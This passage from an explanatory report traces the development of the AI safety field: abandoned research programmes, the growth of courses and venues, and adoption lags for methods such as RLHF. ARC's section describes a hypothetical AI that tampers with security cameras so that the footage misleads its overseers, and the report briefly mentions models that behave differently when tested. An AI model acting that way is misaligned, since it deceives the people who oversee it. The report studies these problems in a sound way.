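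Another idea was to penalise the robot for its influence, measured by how precisely it could control its surroundings. By that measure, a button that cuts the power to a million homes counts as only one bit of influence, because the robot can only press it or leave it alone. These penalties also need a sensible way to measure distance between states of the world, which is feasible in a small simulation but much harder for an AI agent that sends emails and edits code. Developers now rely mostly on feedback and written principles to teach models what to leave alone.

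### MIRI: from theory to politics

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, has changed both its goals and its methods. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded it in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because he assumed a more intelligent system would also be more moral. He concluded that this assumption was wrong, and around 2003 the organisation turned to making such AI safe.

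MIRI's 2014 research agenda was agent foundations. Standard theories of rational choice usually put the decision-maker outside the world it reasons about, like a player looking at a chessboard. A real AI system is a small part of its environment and may have to reason about itself. MIRI wanted a theory of such agents. One result was logical induction, a way to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted.

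In 2017 MIRI began exploring new research directions alongside this work. MIRI (2018) said it was looking for alternatives to gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks, that would be easier to understand and control. The staff built software to test their ideas but kept the technical details private. They were optimistic, and wrote that "none of us expect this research to die soon".

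In December 2020 Nate Soares, who led MIRI, announced that this research had largely failed. Neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. Because MIRI had withheld the details, other researchers had little chance to learn what had gone wrong.

MIRI made policy and communication its priorities in 2023, and now argues for an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Its leaders had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and had found politicians and the public more receptive than expected. The agent foundations team left in June 2024. MIRI (2024) explained that Soares and Yudkowsky had become increasingly pessimistic that such work would produce significant results soon enough. In August, former team member Abram Demski wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that he had been unemployed for over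 a month and had not yet found funding.

The programme reappeared elsewhere two years later. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 461* that researchers from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team and Timaeus, an alignment theory startup, had formed a nonprofit because they thought alignment research was "not on track". They first called it Sequent, then renamed it Resolution. Its launch statement describes theoretical and experimental bets, "all of which could fail", and Resolution plans to use AI heavily to speed them up.

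In July 2026 the grant-maker Coefficient Giving committed $160 million to Resolution, a new organisation. Resolution says that $108 million is guaranteed and the rest depends on its hiring and computing needs. The funder's chief executive called the commitment "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet" (Pirate Wires, 2026). Gillen's *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* introduces the five-person team, which includes Demski and his former MIRI colleague Scott Garrabrant. Gillen shares much of MIRI's pessimism. He thinks most safety research will be of little use if superintelligence arrives soon, and that slowing its development is generally a higher priority.

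### Ought: from an experiment to a product

Iterated amplification works only if people can break hard questions into easier ones. The nonprofit Ought set out to test this idea, which it called factored cognition. In its purest form, each person works on a small piece of a problem and sees little of the rest. If this worked, a group could check every step of an argument too long for any one person to follow.

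Ought later applied the idea to language models. It released a software library and a tutorial for splitting up questions, and built Elicit, an AI research assistant. It argued that building products was one of the best ways to influence AI safety.

In September 2023 Ought turned Elicit into a separate company, sold it the intellectual property and transferred most of Ought's staff to it. According to Ought (2023), the board thought this was the best way for Elicit to raise money and grow, and the new company had already raised $9 million. The board expected Ought itself to do very little for the next few years, though it might resume work if Elicit made a profit.

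The board's explanation concerned money and growth, and did not assess factored cognition. When a reader asked who was still researching the idea, Ought's Andreas Stuhlmüller, in *All of stuhlmueller's Comments + Replies*, named researchers at New York University and OpenAI. He also pointed to work that made models reason in separate steps but did not use Ought's term for it.

### The Alignment Research Center: a problem without a solution

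Paul Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in 2021. It had an evaluation team, which became METR, and a theory group. The theory group's first report, *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), describes a hypothetical model that predicts what security cameras will show. A planning program then chooses actions that lead to good-looking footage. Some of those actions tamper with the cameras, so the footage looks fine while something terrible happens. The model may represent the tampering internally, and the problem is to get it to report this.

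Training the model on questions that people can answer doesn't ensure that it will report what it represents as true. A model that reports what a person watching the footage would believe would do equally well in that training. The two kinds of model give different answers only when the footage misleads people, and in those cases people can't provide the right answer.

ARC invited outsiders to propose solutions and looked for a counterexample to each. In the first round, in early 2022, ARC evaluated 30 proposals and gave $70,000 to eight people, but nobody solved the problem. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) describes the idea as philosophically sensible but reports difficulty thinking of experiments that would test it on existing models.

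ARC next studied heuristic arguments, which estimate the result of a calculation without proving it, typically by treating its parts as independent unless there is a reason not to. If researchers could explain why a model normally gives a certain answer, they might notice when it gave the same answer for a different reason, such as tampering.

In 2025 ARC adopted a narrower goal, to predict a network's average behaviour at least as well as random testing does. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives an example of why this could matter. Suppose a model causes a catastrophe only when three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The chance of a catastrophe is then

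10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

Random testing would need about 10¹⁸ runs to measure this, which would take over 30 years at a billion runs a second. Someone who knew about the three conditions could measure each separately, with about three million runs in total.

ARC conjectures that a suitable explanation of a network always allows an estimate at least as good as random testing with the same computing time. Testing with 1/ε² runs gives an average squared error of ε² times the variance of the output, so the target is roughly

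(estimate − true average)² ≤ ε² × variance

The first version of this conjecture had a loophole, because the explanation could simply state the answer. ARC therefore requires the method to work on average for randomly chosen questions about the network.

ARC's method must also derive its estimate from the network's structure. With ordinary sampling, researchers who see a model behave well in a hundred tests assume that it behaves well elsewhere. ARC's method allows a conclusion about the untested cases only if something in the structure supports it. This would be valuable for models that recognise when they are being tested.

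By 2026 ARC had an algorithm that beat random testing on simple networks with random weights. Trained networks are harder because training adds structure that the method must find and describe. According to ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), the group does not fully understand even one non-trivial problem of this kind. The plan to detect answers given for the wrong reasons is mostly "on the back burner" because nobody has managed to state it as a precise conjecture.

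The programme is also very small, with between 1 and 10 full-time equivalent staff according to Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations*. Christiano left in 2024 to lead AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute but returned to run ARC in 2026. He gives the programme about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes the researchers' work obsolete.

### Superalignment: ten months of a four-year plan

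In July 2023, OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, led by Jan Leike and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. The team aimed to solve the alignment of superintelligent AI within four years. Leike interpreted this as by mid-2027 on AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by the time of the announcement.

Six anonymous sources said the team never received anything close to the promised 20% of OpenAI's computing power (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for extra chips. One source said nobody had told the team whether the promise meant 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or very little until the end. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

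Sutskever, who had voted to remove Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, stopped working at OpenAI after Altman returned. Sources told Fortune (2024) that the Superalignment team had lost the only person with enough influence to argue for its computing power, though one said the shortage had begun earlier. Sutskever and Leike both resigned in May 2024, and Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. Fortune reported that other research groups would take over its work.

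Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, answered Leike by calling for rigorous testing and a "very tight feedback loop". Kahn saw this as a shift from theorising about future AI to testing models under development. More safety staff left over the summer. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned in April, told Fortune (2024) that only about 16 of roughly 30 people working on the safety of human-level AI remained.

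The team's main output was the study of weak-to-strong generalisation by Burns and colleagues. The team had less than a quarter of its planned time, so its closure is poor evidence about whether its approach could have worked.

### Why the programmes ended

| Programme | Did the idea fail? | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Penalties for side effects | Partly | AI technology changed |
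| MIRI's undisclosed research | Yes, in its leaders' judgement | The idea failed |
| MIRI's agent foundations | Not shown | Leaders thought AI was advancing too fast |
| Ought's factored cognition | Not shown | The board put the product first |
| ARC's latent-knowledge research | No solution found | Researchers chose a narrower goal |
| OpenAI's Superalignment | Barely tested | Lost leaders, lack of computing power and a company decision |

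MIRI's undisclosed research is the only programme here that its own leaders said had failed. Lack of money explains little about why these programmes stalled or ended. MIRI's finances were strong when it expanded its research in 2018, Elicit had investors, and OpenAI had plenty of chips but gave them to other teams. Demski did lose funding, but only as a result of MIRI's decision.

These causes have different implications for the field's maturity. A failed idea can be a sign of progress if other researchers learn from it. When a company closes a promising team for reasons unrelated to science, the closure mostly shows that the field depends on a few employers.

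### What the turnover says about the field

The pessimistic view is that AI safety lacks settled foundations. Programmes in an established science often end because somebody answers their question or finds a better method, but most of these programmes ended or changed course with their central question unanswered. MIRI's own staff argued in 2018 that fields grow quickly once somebody turns good intuitions into precise ideas that others can use, as James Clerk Maxwell did when he condensed Michael Faraday's long notes on electromagnetism into a few equations. None of the four organisations has produced anything comparable for AI safety.

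The usual reply to concerns about abandoned programmes is that young fields try many ideas and drop most of them. Fewer than half of the topics in the 2018 network study became densely connected communities, and quantum computing also started slowly. Closing a programme can also free people for better work. Leike went on to lead alignment research at Anthropic, and Demski and Garrabrant have returned to agent foundations.

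This continuity is real, but it depends on a few people. Christiano helped write the 2016 list, co-wrote the original papers on debate and amplification, sat on Ought's board and founded ARC. When the same person takes an idea from one organisation to the next, its survival is little evidence that anyone else finds it useful.

ARC's question of how to elicit a model's latent knowledge has lasted better than its early attempts to answer it. Other groups have since worked on the question. EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes work on it there, and Anthropic's tools for turning activations into text, which came out of interpretability research, address much the same problem.

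### A test of reuse

One way to measure how settled a subfield is would be to calculate

reuse = papers in 2026 whose main method dates from 2021 or earlier / all papers in 2026

A high share would mean that researchers are building on established methods. Nobody appears to have made this count for AI safety, but the cases allow a rough comparison.

In agent foundations, the new team's current projects draw more directly on its own members' recent work than on older results. Gillen does list ten earlier results that the team wants to build on, and nine of them, including logical induction, are more than five years old. ARC's programme is too young to do well on reuse of older results. Its first report is only five years old, and its current goal dates from 2025, although that goal grew out of the 2022 work on heuristic arguments. Weak-to-strong generalisation dates from 2023, so it is also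 too recent to pass. Ought's method survives mainly as the general practice of splitting up tasks, which is too broad to count as reuse.

Outside these programmes, RLHF easily passes the test because developers still use it. Adversarial training also passes, but researchers have reused it since 2014 without solving the problem, which shows the limits of the test. A low score can also be misleading, because researchers may need new methods when the models they study change so quickly.

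A more informative measure would count only reuse by people who did not help invent the method. RLHF would still pass by a wide margin, but agent foundations would do much worse, because three of the new team's five members come from MIRI's old team.

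## Courses, textbooks and venues, and what machine learning already supplied

New researchers mostly learn a field's methods through courses, textbooks and regular meetings. AI safety had its first workshops at large conferences in 2016, its first widely taken course in 2021 and its first textbooks in 2024.

### Guests at machine-learning conferences

In April 2016, two months before *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* came out, its co-author Jacob Steinhardt invited papers for a workshop at ICML, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. In the notice, *CfP* (Steinhardt, 2016), he asked how anyone could be confident that a system that had performed well in the past would do so on new or hostile inputs, and gave self-driving cars and surgical assistants as examples. Two of the six organisers worked at MIRI, but the notice did not mention superintelligence.

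MIRI also planned events around ICML. Its *Colloquium Series on Robust and Beneficial AI* describes three weeks of talks and workshops in Berkeley, scheduled to end the day before the conference. Steinhardt's workshop ran again later that year at NIPS (now NeurIPS), with 29 papers. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge co-sponsored it. CSER's *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild* explains that such workshops make safety part of the wider field and give researchers somewhere to publish.

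Discussion of existential risks came later to these conferences. The announcement *NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop 2022* describes the workshop as the first at a top machine-learning conference, to its organisers' knowledge, to emphasise and explicitly discuss such risks. The organisers offered $100,000 in prizes, half of it for papers that explained how their work related to those risks.

Mechanistic interpretability got its own academic workshop at ICML 2024, though language researchers had been meeting to discuss the inner workings of neural networks since 2018. *Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop Happening at ICML 2024* calls the event a "lagging indicator" of the subfield's growing legitimacy. The second workshop, at NeurIPS 2025, drew more than 600 people, according to *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno's proposal for a third at ICML 2026.

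The size of the host conferences helps explain the crowd. ICML received 9,653 submissions in 2024, according to Paper Copilot's *ICML 2024 Venue Overview*, and 23,918 in 2026, according to Heidelberg University's *ICML 2026* (2026). NeurIPS received 21,575 in 2025. Hundreds of people at a workshop show that a topic has an audience, but many of them were presumably attending the conference anyway.

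Conferences devoted to AI safety came late. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, for example, held its first in Paris in February 2025.

### From a reading group to training programmes

The first widely taken course grew out of a struggling reading group in Cambridge. Newcomers couldn't follow the papers and didn't come back, while experienced members kept explaining the same basics. In late 2020 Richard Ngo, then a doctoral student there, offered to put together a curriculum. The organisers tried it out in early 2021 on the leaders of ten local AI safety groups, who could then teach others. For the second round that summer, they expected about 50 applications and got more than 250. They accepted 168 people, and about 120 of them attended at least three-quarters of the discussions.

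The course became the basis of an organisation, BlueDot Impact, whose *About us* page reports 400 participants in its first AI safety course in 2022 and more than 10,000 people trained by 2026. The larger figure includes people who took courses on AI governance and biosecurity. Most of these people won't become researchers, since the original course took only a few hours a week.

MATS, the mentoring programme, prepares people for research more directly. It began as a trial in late 2021 (*ML Alignment Theory Program under Evan Hubinger*, ozhang, evhub and Victor W, 2021). By 2026, according to MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, 631 researchers had taken part and produced more than 220 papers. MATS also reports that 75% of its alumni now work in the field. That share is high partly because MATS chooses people who are already likely to stay.

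ARENA teaches the engineering skills that such research needs. *AI Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA)* advertised a six-week course in London, ARENA's second, for May 2023. Three years later, 571 people applied for the five-week eighth course, and 26 finished it. The *ARENA 8.0 Impact Report* lists epidemiology, neuroscience and particle physics among their backgrounds, and 12 of the 26 had or were pursuing doctorates.

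ARENA's second week shows how quickly research can become teaching material. Participants reproduce results from key interpretability papers, and the topics include sparse autoencoders and indirect object identification. Finding the circuit for the latter task in GPT-2 small was a research project in 2022. Participants' average confidence at identifying circuits rose from 4.3 to 7.9 out of 10. These are self-assessments at the end of an enjoyable course, so they are weak evidence of research ability. Six participants had full-time safety jobs lined up when they left, but all six had received their offers before the course began.

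Universities have been slower to teach the subject formally, though Stuart Russell and Andrew Critch taught a graduate course at Berkeley on the safety of human-level AI in 2018. Much university teaching is still informal. MIT AI Alignment's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), for instance, is an eight-week reading group with no work outside its weekly meetings. It is hard to say how common credit-bearing courses are, because nobody appears to have surveyed computer science departments about them, as researchers surveyed American medical schools about ethics courses in 1972.

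### Textbooks, and how older fields compare

Two textbooks appeared in 2024. The Center for AI Safety announced *AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, an online book with an accompanying course, whose print edition is *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (Hendrycks, 2025). *AI Safety Atlas* (Grey, Segerie and colleagues, 2024) is an online textbook from a French research centre.

The table compares these dates with those of four older fields. The numbers in brackets are years after the founding event. The last column shows how choosing a different founding event would change the wait for a textbook.

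| Field | Founding event | Early course | Early venue | Early textbook | Textbook wait from another start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | Structure of DNA, 1953 | Cold Spring Harbor phage course, 1945 (8 years before) | *Journal of Molecular Biology*, 1959 (6) | Watson's *Molecular Biology of the Gene*, 1965 (12) | 27 years, from the first use of the name in 1938 |
| Public-key cryptography | Diffie and Hellman's paper, 1976 | No clear first | CRYPTO conference, 1981 (5) | Denning's *Cryptography and Data Security*, 1982 (6) | 12 years, from secret British work in 1970 |
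| Quantum computing | Feynman's paper, 1982 | Preskill's course at Caltech, 1997 (15) | QIP workshop, 1998 (16) | Nielsen and Chuang's *Quantum Computation and Quantum Information*, 2000 (18) | 6 years, from Shor's algorithm in 1994 |
| Bioethics | Hastings Center, 1969 | Harvard School of Public Health, 1972 (3) | *Hastings Center Report*, 1971 (2) | Beauchamp and Childress's *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, 1979 (10) | 19 years, from the first conferences around 1960 |
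| AI safety | *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, 2016 | The Cambridge course, 2021 (5) | ICML workshop, 2016 (0) | The two books of 2024 (8) | 21 years, from MIRI's turn to safety around 2003 |

AI safety had a textbook after eight years, later than public-key cryptography but sooner than the other three fields. That is fairly quick but not unusual. With the alternative starting dates, it would be the second slowest, ahead of only molecular biology.

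1976 is clearly a better starting date for cryptography than the earlier British work, which was secret, so nobody outside could build a field on it. There is a good case for starting quantum computing in 1994, because the field barely grew before then. AI safety's earlier start is harder to dismiss, because MIRI published its ideas openly for years before 2016, even if few machine-learning researchers took them up.

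The "0" for AI safety's first venue also makes the field look faster than it was, because it counts a workshop at another field's conference, whereas CRYPTO was a cryptography conference from the start. If only dedicated conferences count, and the Paris meeting was the first for AI safety, the field took nine years to get one, compared with five for cryptography.

Publishing a textbook also matters less than getting people to use it. Muehlhauser quotes the historian Robert Baker on why the bioethics textbook had so much influence. When American medical schools didn't require courses in medical ethics, nobody published a textbook because there was no market for one. When the schools began requiring them, Beauchamp and Childress's book was available, and students learned to discuss cases in terms of its four principles: autonomy, justice, doing good and avoiding harm. AI safety's textbooks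 came out without any such requirement. Philanthropy paid for the *AI Safety Atlas*, and the Center for AI Safety ran the first course for its own book. Their publication dates are evidence that the field had willing authors and funders by 2024, but they aren't evidence that it had agreed on what students should learn.

### What machine learning supplied

One explanation for AI safety's fast growth is that it borrowed most of what a new field normally has to build. Machine learning already had:

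- Trained researchers. Someone who can train and test a neural network has most of the skills needed for an interpretability or robustness experiment.
- Conferences. NeurIPS (2025) had 21,921 technical reviewers that year, and safety papers went through the same review as everything else.
- arXiv. Authors can put a paper online within days, without waiting for a journal.
- Open-weight models, which anyone can download and take apart. OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019, and interpretability researchers were still using it years later.
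- Software. PyTorch, a free library for building neural networks, is standard across machine learning, and participants at ARENA use it to build a copy of GPT-2 in a day.
- Computing. The chips and cloud services already existed, so a safety programme could rent them. MATS allows each fellow $2,000 of computing a week, more than the weekly stipend of $1,250.

Carbon nanotubes are the closest parallel among the older fields, since many of their first researchers came already trained on similar forms of carbon.

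The epidemic model of how fields grow gives a sense of how much this can matter. With its values for H5N1 influenza, a field that needed 4.5 years to train each newcomer would double every 3.6 years. Suppose instead that newcomers already know machine learning. They could take ARENA's five weeks and MATS's twelve and start publishing within about half a year. The same formula then gives a growth rate of about 0.55 a year and a doubling time of

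ln 2 / 0.55 ≈ 1.3 years

The field would grow almost three times as fast, even if the topic's appeal and the length of careers stayed the same. Nobody has fitted these values to AI safety, so the calculation only shows how large the effect of shorter training could be.

The expansion of the main conferences also accounts for about a third of the growth rate of safety papers there from 2019 to 2025. The other two-thirds came from safety's rising share of the papers. The wider machine learning field largely supplied that increase too, because people outside safety organisations wrote most of the additional papers.

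The claim that AI safety borrowed its speed is therefore mostly right, at least for publications. But earlier fields also borrowed from established ones, so this sets AI safety apart less than it might seem to. Bioethics recruited theologians and philosophers. Max Delbrück, who started the phage course in the table, had trained as a physicist. In a few weeks each summer, his course taught scientists from other fields to work with viruses that infect bacteria, much as ARENA now teaches people to work with neural networks. AI safety is unusual in how large the field it could borrow from was, and how fast that field was growing.

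Experienced supervisors are harder to borrow from machine learning. Researchers trained there know how to run experiments, but learning which safety experiments are worth running takes years in the field. Many safety fellowships accept fewer than 3% of their applicants, so there is no shortage of talented beginners, but few people know the problems well enough to guide them. Employers have responded by favouring candidates who can work with little supervision.

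### Does growth follow borrowing?

If borrowing from machine learning explains the speed, the subfields that borrowed most should have grown fastest. Interpretability and adversarial robustness borrowed the most, since their experiments use standard models and software and their results suit machine learning conferences. Agent foundations borrowed the least, because it draws mainly on logic, probability and decision theory, and better graphics chips don't help much with proofs.

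The extremes fit the prediction. The shares in *Whose Safety?* imply that papers on understanding models rose from 19 in 2020 to about 417 in 2025, while papers on agent foundations rose from 6 to about 8. Robustness fits less well, because interpretability overtook it in 2023. This is probably because robustness had boomed earlier as a machine learning topic, and researchers had already written thousands of papers on it.

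This test is partly circular, however, because it counts papers at machine-learning conferences, and researchers in agent foundations often publish elsewhere. What newcomers work on is a fairer measure. The founders of MATS set it up to increase the number of people working on alignment theory, but two years later 52% of the fellows' presentations featured interpretability, according to the *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*. The available mentors must have influenced this, but it also happened because a newcomer with three months can finish an interpretability experiment much more easily than a new theory of agency.

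Dangerous-capability evaluation uses machine learning's models and software, but it has few conference papers and depends on specialists in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. It grew more because companies and governments wanted the tests than because of conferences. A subfield can therefore grow quickly without much help from conferences if somebody else needs its results.

### What else came with the borrowing

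Critics can argue that AI safety took on machine learning's bad habits along with its resources. One is benchmark-chasing, or improving a score without checking that it still measures anything useful. The two subfields that borrowed most have both done this. Robustness researchers spent years raising their scores on small photographs, and designers of sparse autoencoders competed on a measure that poorly predicted whether the tools were useful.

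A related worry is that conferences influence which problems people choose. When MATS mentors assessed 56 fellows in that winter's programme, they thought 77% could write a first-author paper for a top conference. Asking this is sensible when fellows need jobs, but it rewards projects that reviewers will like. *MLSN #3*, an issue of a newsletter on machine-learning safety, opens with robustness, which machine-learning researchers already accepted as a topic. The newsletter was meant to be "palatable to the broader machine learning research community". The prizes at NeurIPS in 2022 suggest the same pressure. The organisers set aside $50,000 for papers that discussed existential risk, presumably because few papers did so already.

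Conferences put pressure on researchers to please reviewers, but conference researchers also supplied much of the field's self-criticism, including the attacks that broke one published defence after another. MIRI's undisclosed research avoided that pressure but went without outside criticism. Organisers can also change the incentives. The 2024 interpretability workshop invited negative results, software and position papers, which a main conference often undervalues. If safety researchers had ignored what researchers in neighbouring fields respected, they might have been shut out, as cryobiologists shut advocates of cryonics out of their society.

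These replies are more convincing about the quality of the work than about the choice of topics. Of the 2,328 safety papers at the three conferences, only 9 were mainly about control and 5 about model organisms, which are models that researchers train to misbehave in order to study them. The true numbers must be somewhat higher, since each paper could have only one label. Even so, a doctoral student looking for a thesis topic in the proceedings would find hundreds of papers on interpretability and could easily miss both areas.

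## How long safety research takes to reach frontier developers

Courses and conferences spread a safety method among researchers, but the method makes AI systems safer only when developers use it. The adoption lag is the time between a method's first publication and its first documented use by a frontier developer. This lag has been a few months for some methods and about five years for others. Debate has gone more than eight years without a documented use.

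The lag runs from a method's first publication to its first use by a frontier developer, and both dates are open to argument. Most methods grow out of earlier ones, so several papers could count as the first publication. A developer that co-wrote the original paper has, in a sense, used the method from the start, so it is more informative to count only models that the developer offers to customers or is about to release. Even then, a trial is different from routine use, when the method becomes the default. Developers also keep much of their training secret, so the first documented use may come well after the first actual use.

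### RLHF, from simulated robots to ChatGPT

RLHF has the best-documented history. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which they preferred. A reward model learned to predict the choices with the formula

P(clip 1 preferred) = e^(R₁) / (e^(R₁) + e^(R₂))

where R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards that the model assigns to each clip. If the totals are equal, the probability is 50%. If R₁ is higher by 1, it is 73%. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of this feedback, although nobody knew how to write a reward for backflips by hand.

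The method then took more than five years to reach ChatGPT:

- **June 2017:** Christiano and colleagues publish their paper.
- **September 2019:** *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) applies the method to language models that have already learned from large amounts of text. People prefer the model's summaries to human-written ones, but like a simple copy of the article's first three sentences even better.
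- **September 2020:** In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), people prefer the model's summaries of Reddit posts to the original human ones.
- **January 2021:** OpenAI gives customers an early version of InstructGPT, a form of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions.
- **January 2022:** InstructGPT becomes the default for customers who build on OpenAI's models. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) calls this the first time the company's alignment research has reached its product.
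- **March 2022:** OpenAI's researchers publish the full InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022).
- **November 2022:** OpenAI releases ChatGPT.

The table shows how much the lag depends on the dates.

| Starting point | To first trial with customers, January 2021 | To default, January 2022 | To ChatGPT, November 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early work on learning from human feedback, 2009 | About 12 years | About 13 years | About 13 years |
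| Christiano and colleagues, June 2017 | 3.6 years | 4.6 years | 5.4 years |
| First use on pretrained language models, September 2019 | 1.3 years | 2.3 years | 3.2 years |
| InstructGPT paper, March 2022 | −1.2 years | −0.1 years | 0.7 years |

2017 is the most natural year to start measuring the lag. Christiano and colleagues cite experiments with human feedback from as early as 2009, and they took their basic approach from papers published in 2012 and 2014, but those papers dealt with much simpler tasks. The lag is negative when a company publishes a method after its customers already have it. This can happen with company research in general, and it makes the lag look shorter than the time the work took.

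The best end date is harder to choose, because the models that became the default in January 2022 did not strictly use RLHF. OpenAI credited RLHF in its announcement, but said in a footnote that the deployed models used a "similar but slightly different" method. According to *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, OpenAI trained one of them, text-davinci-002, without reinforcement learning, to imitate human-written answers and model answers that people had rated 7 out of 7. The post's writer had discussed the model's odd behaviour "due to RLHF" with dozens of people for months, and nobody had corrected the mistake. ChatGPT did use RLHF, according to its release announcement (OpenAI, 2022). The lag is therefore 3.6 years if any training on this kind of human feedback counts, and 5.4 years if only RLHF does.

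### Six methods compared

| Method | First publication | First documented use | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | June 2017 | January 2021 or November 2022 | 3.6 or 5.4 years |
| Constitutional AI | December 2022 | March 2023, first public Claude | 3 months |
| Classifier safeguards | January 2025 | May 2025, Claude Opus 4 | 4 months |
| Dangerous-capability evaluation | May 2023 | March 2023, GPT-4 | −2 months |
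| Interpretability in audits | 2020 | 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | About 5 years |
| Debate | May 2018 | None by late 2026 | More than 8 years |

The short lags are the least certain. The lag for classifier safeguards starts with Anthropic's paper on Constitutional Classifiers, but OpenAI already offered filters for unsafe outputs in January 2022. The lag for capability evaluation is negative because the paper by Shevlane and colleagues came out two months after the tests of GPT-4.

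The table includes debate, even though its lag has not ended, because counting only adopted methods would make research seem to reach frontier developers faster than it does. A median can include unfinished lags because it depends only on their order. The median lag for these six methods is two to three years. Adding iterated amplification and penalties for side effects, which no frontier developer is known to have adopted, raises the median to between four and a little over five years. Both figures depend on which methods we list, and there are surely many forgotten proposals that would raise the median further.

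### Medicine's 17 years

People often say that medical research takes 17 years to reach clinical practice. By that standard even RLHF was quick, but the figure is weak. Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011), in *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, reviewed 23 studies of delays in medicine and found that few were comparable. Three had arrived at 17 years by measuring different things:

- One added up separate studies of different stages. A component of its total was itself a range of 6 to 13 years, and allowing for this turns 17 years into anything from 17 to 23.
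- One traced five advances in the care of newborn babies back through four generations of research papers, which took from 13 to 21 years.
- One ran from the discovery of a drug to its sale, and 17 years was the top of its range.

Only one of the 23 studies followed research all the way into use. *How long does biomedical research take* also warns that the agreement on 17 years hides these differences.

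A closer match for the AI lags is the time from a medical paper to a clinical guideline that cites it. In one British study included by Morris and colleagues, the median was 8 years and the range was 0 to 49. AI developers still look faster, but they skip much of what takes time in medicine, such as ethical approval and several rounds of human trials. The lag also depends on where we start counting. If we trace RLHF back through earlier papers, as the study of newborn care did, its lag is about 13 years, at the bottom of the medical range.

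Morris and colleagues point out that some delay is necessary to check that a treatment is safe and works. They mention that doctors widely gave heart-attack patients lidocaine as a precaution for 25 years with no evidence that it was effective. Developers adopted dangerous-capability evaluations early, which carries a similar risk.

### Why some methods spread faster

Anthropic developed both Constitutional AI and its classifiers, and had each in use within months. It helps when a method's inventors work for the company that trains the model, because they know its systems and don't have to persuade outsiders to try the idea. But this can't be the whole explanation, because debate came from OpenAI and was adopted more slowly. Company researchers were involved early in all six methods, so the table can't show how much difference their involvement makes.

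A method's effect on the product seems to matter more. OpenAI found that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The extra training used less than 2% as much computing and data as the original training. But it made the model worse at some academic language tasks, and OpenAI worried that developers would be less likely to adopt safety methods with such side effects. OpenAI mostly solved the problem by mixing in some of GPT-3's original training data.

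People disagree about how much RLHF itself helped ChatGPT as a product. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Paul Christiano argues that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had simply trained it to imitate good conversations. A critic in the comments replies that RLHF removed a major obstacle to selling chatbots. The critic's main evidence is Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, which behaved badly in public and supposedly used the next best method, but this relies on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft trained it. Christiano and the critic both think that some kind of training on human examples or judgements made the models much more useful, which is enough to explain why developers wanted it.

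The classifiers are an exception. They increase computing costs and sometimes block harmless requests, yet Anthropic adopted them within four months. Anthropic (2026) says it developed them to comply with its Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stronger safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. A company can therefore quickly adopt a method with such drawbacks if it has already committed to a standard that the method meets.

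Some methods also don't work well until models improve. Christiano writes that he expected debate and related methods to start giving interesting results with one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, and that he was wrong by about two orders of magnitude. This explains several years of debate's lag, but not the years since Khan and colleagues' successful trials in 2024.

There is less evidence on research from outside the companies, and the clearest cases are evaluations. METR released RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, in November 2024. *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) reports that a developer had used it in a model's safety documentation by July 2025, at most eight months later. The November 2025 edition records another developer's use of biology tests by SecureBio, an outside biosecurity group. Tests are easy to adopt because developers can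 run them without changing the model. Adopting an outside training method is riskier, since it could make an expensive model worse.

*Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI* suggests a wider test of whether safety research depends on the most capable models. If it does, advances should come mostly from frontier developers, soon after each new capability appears. Otherwise, lags should be long and variable, and many results should come from academics and nonprofits working with older, open models. The six methods fit neither pattern neatly. Constitutional AI seems to fit the first, but much of interpretability grew out of work on GPT-2 small, which was years behind the best models.

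### Differences between developers

The date when the first developer adopts a practice can be a poor guide to when others do. Anthropic released its first frontier safety framework in September 2023. More than two years later, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted only 12 companies with such a framework, although 20 had signed the Seoul commitments.

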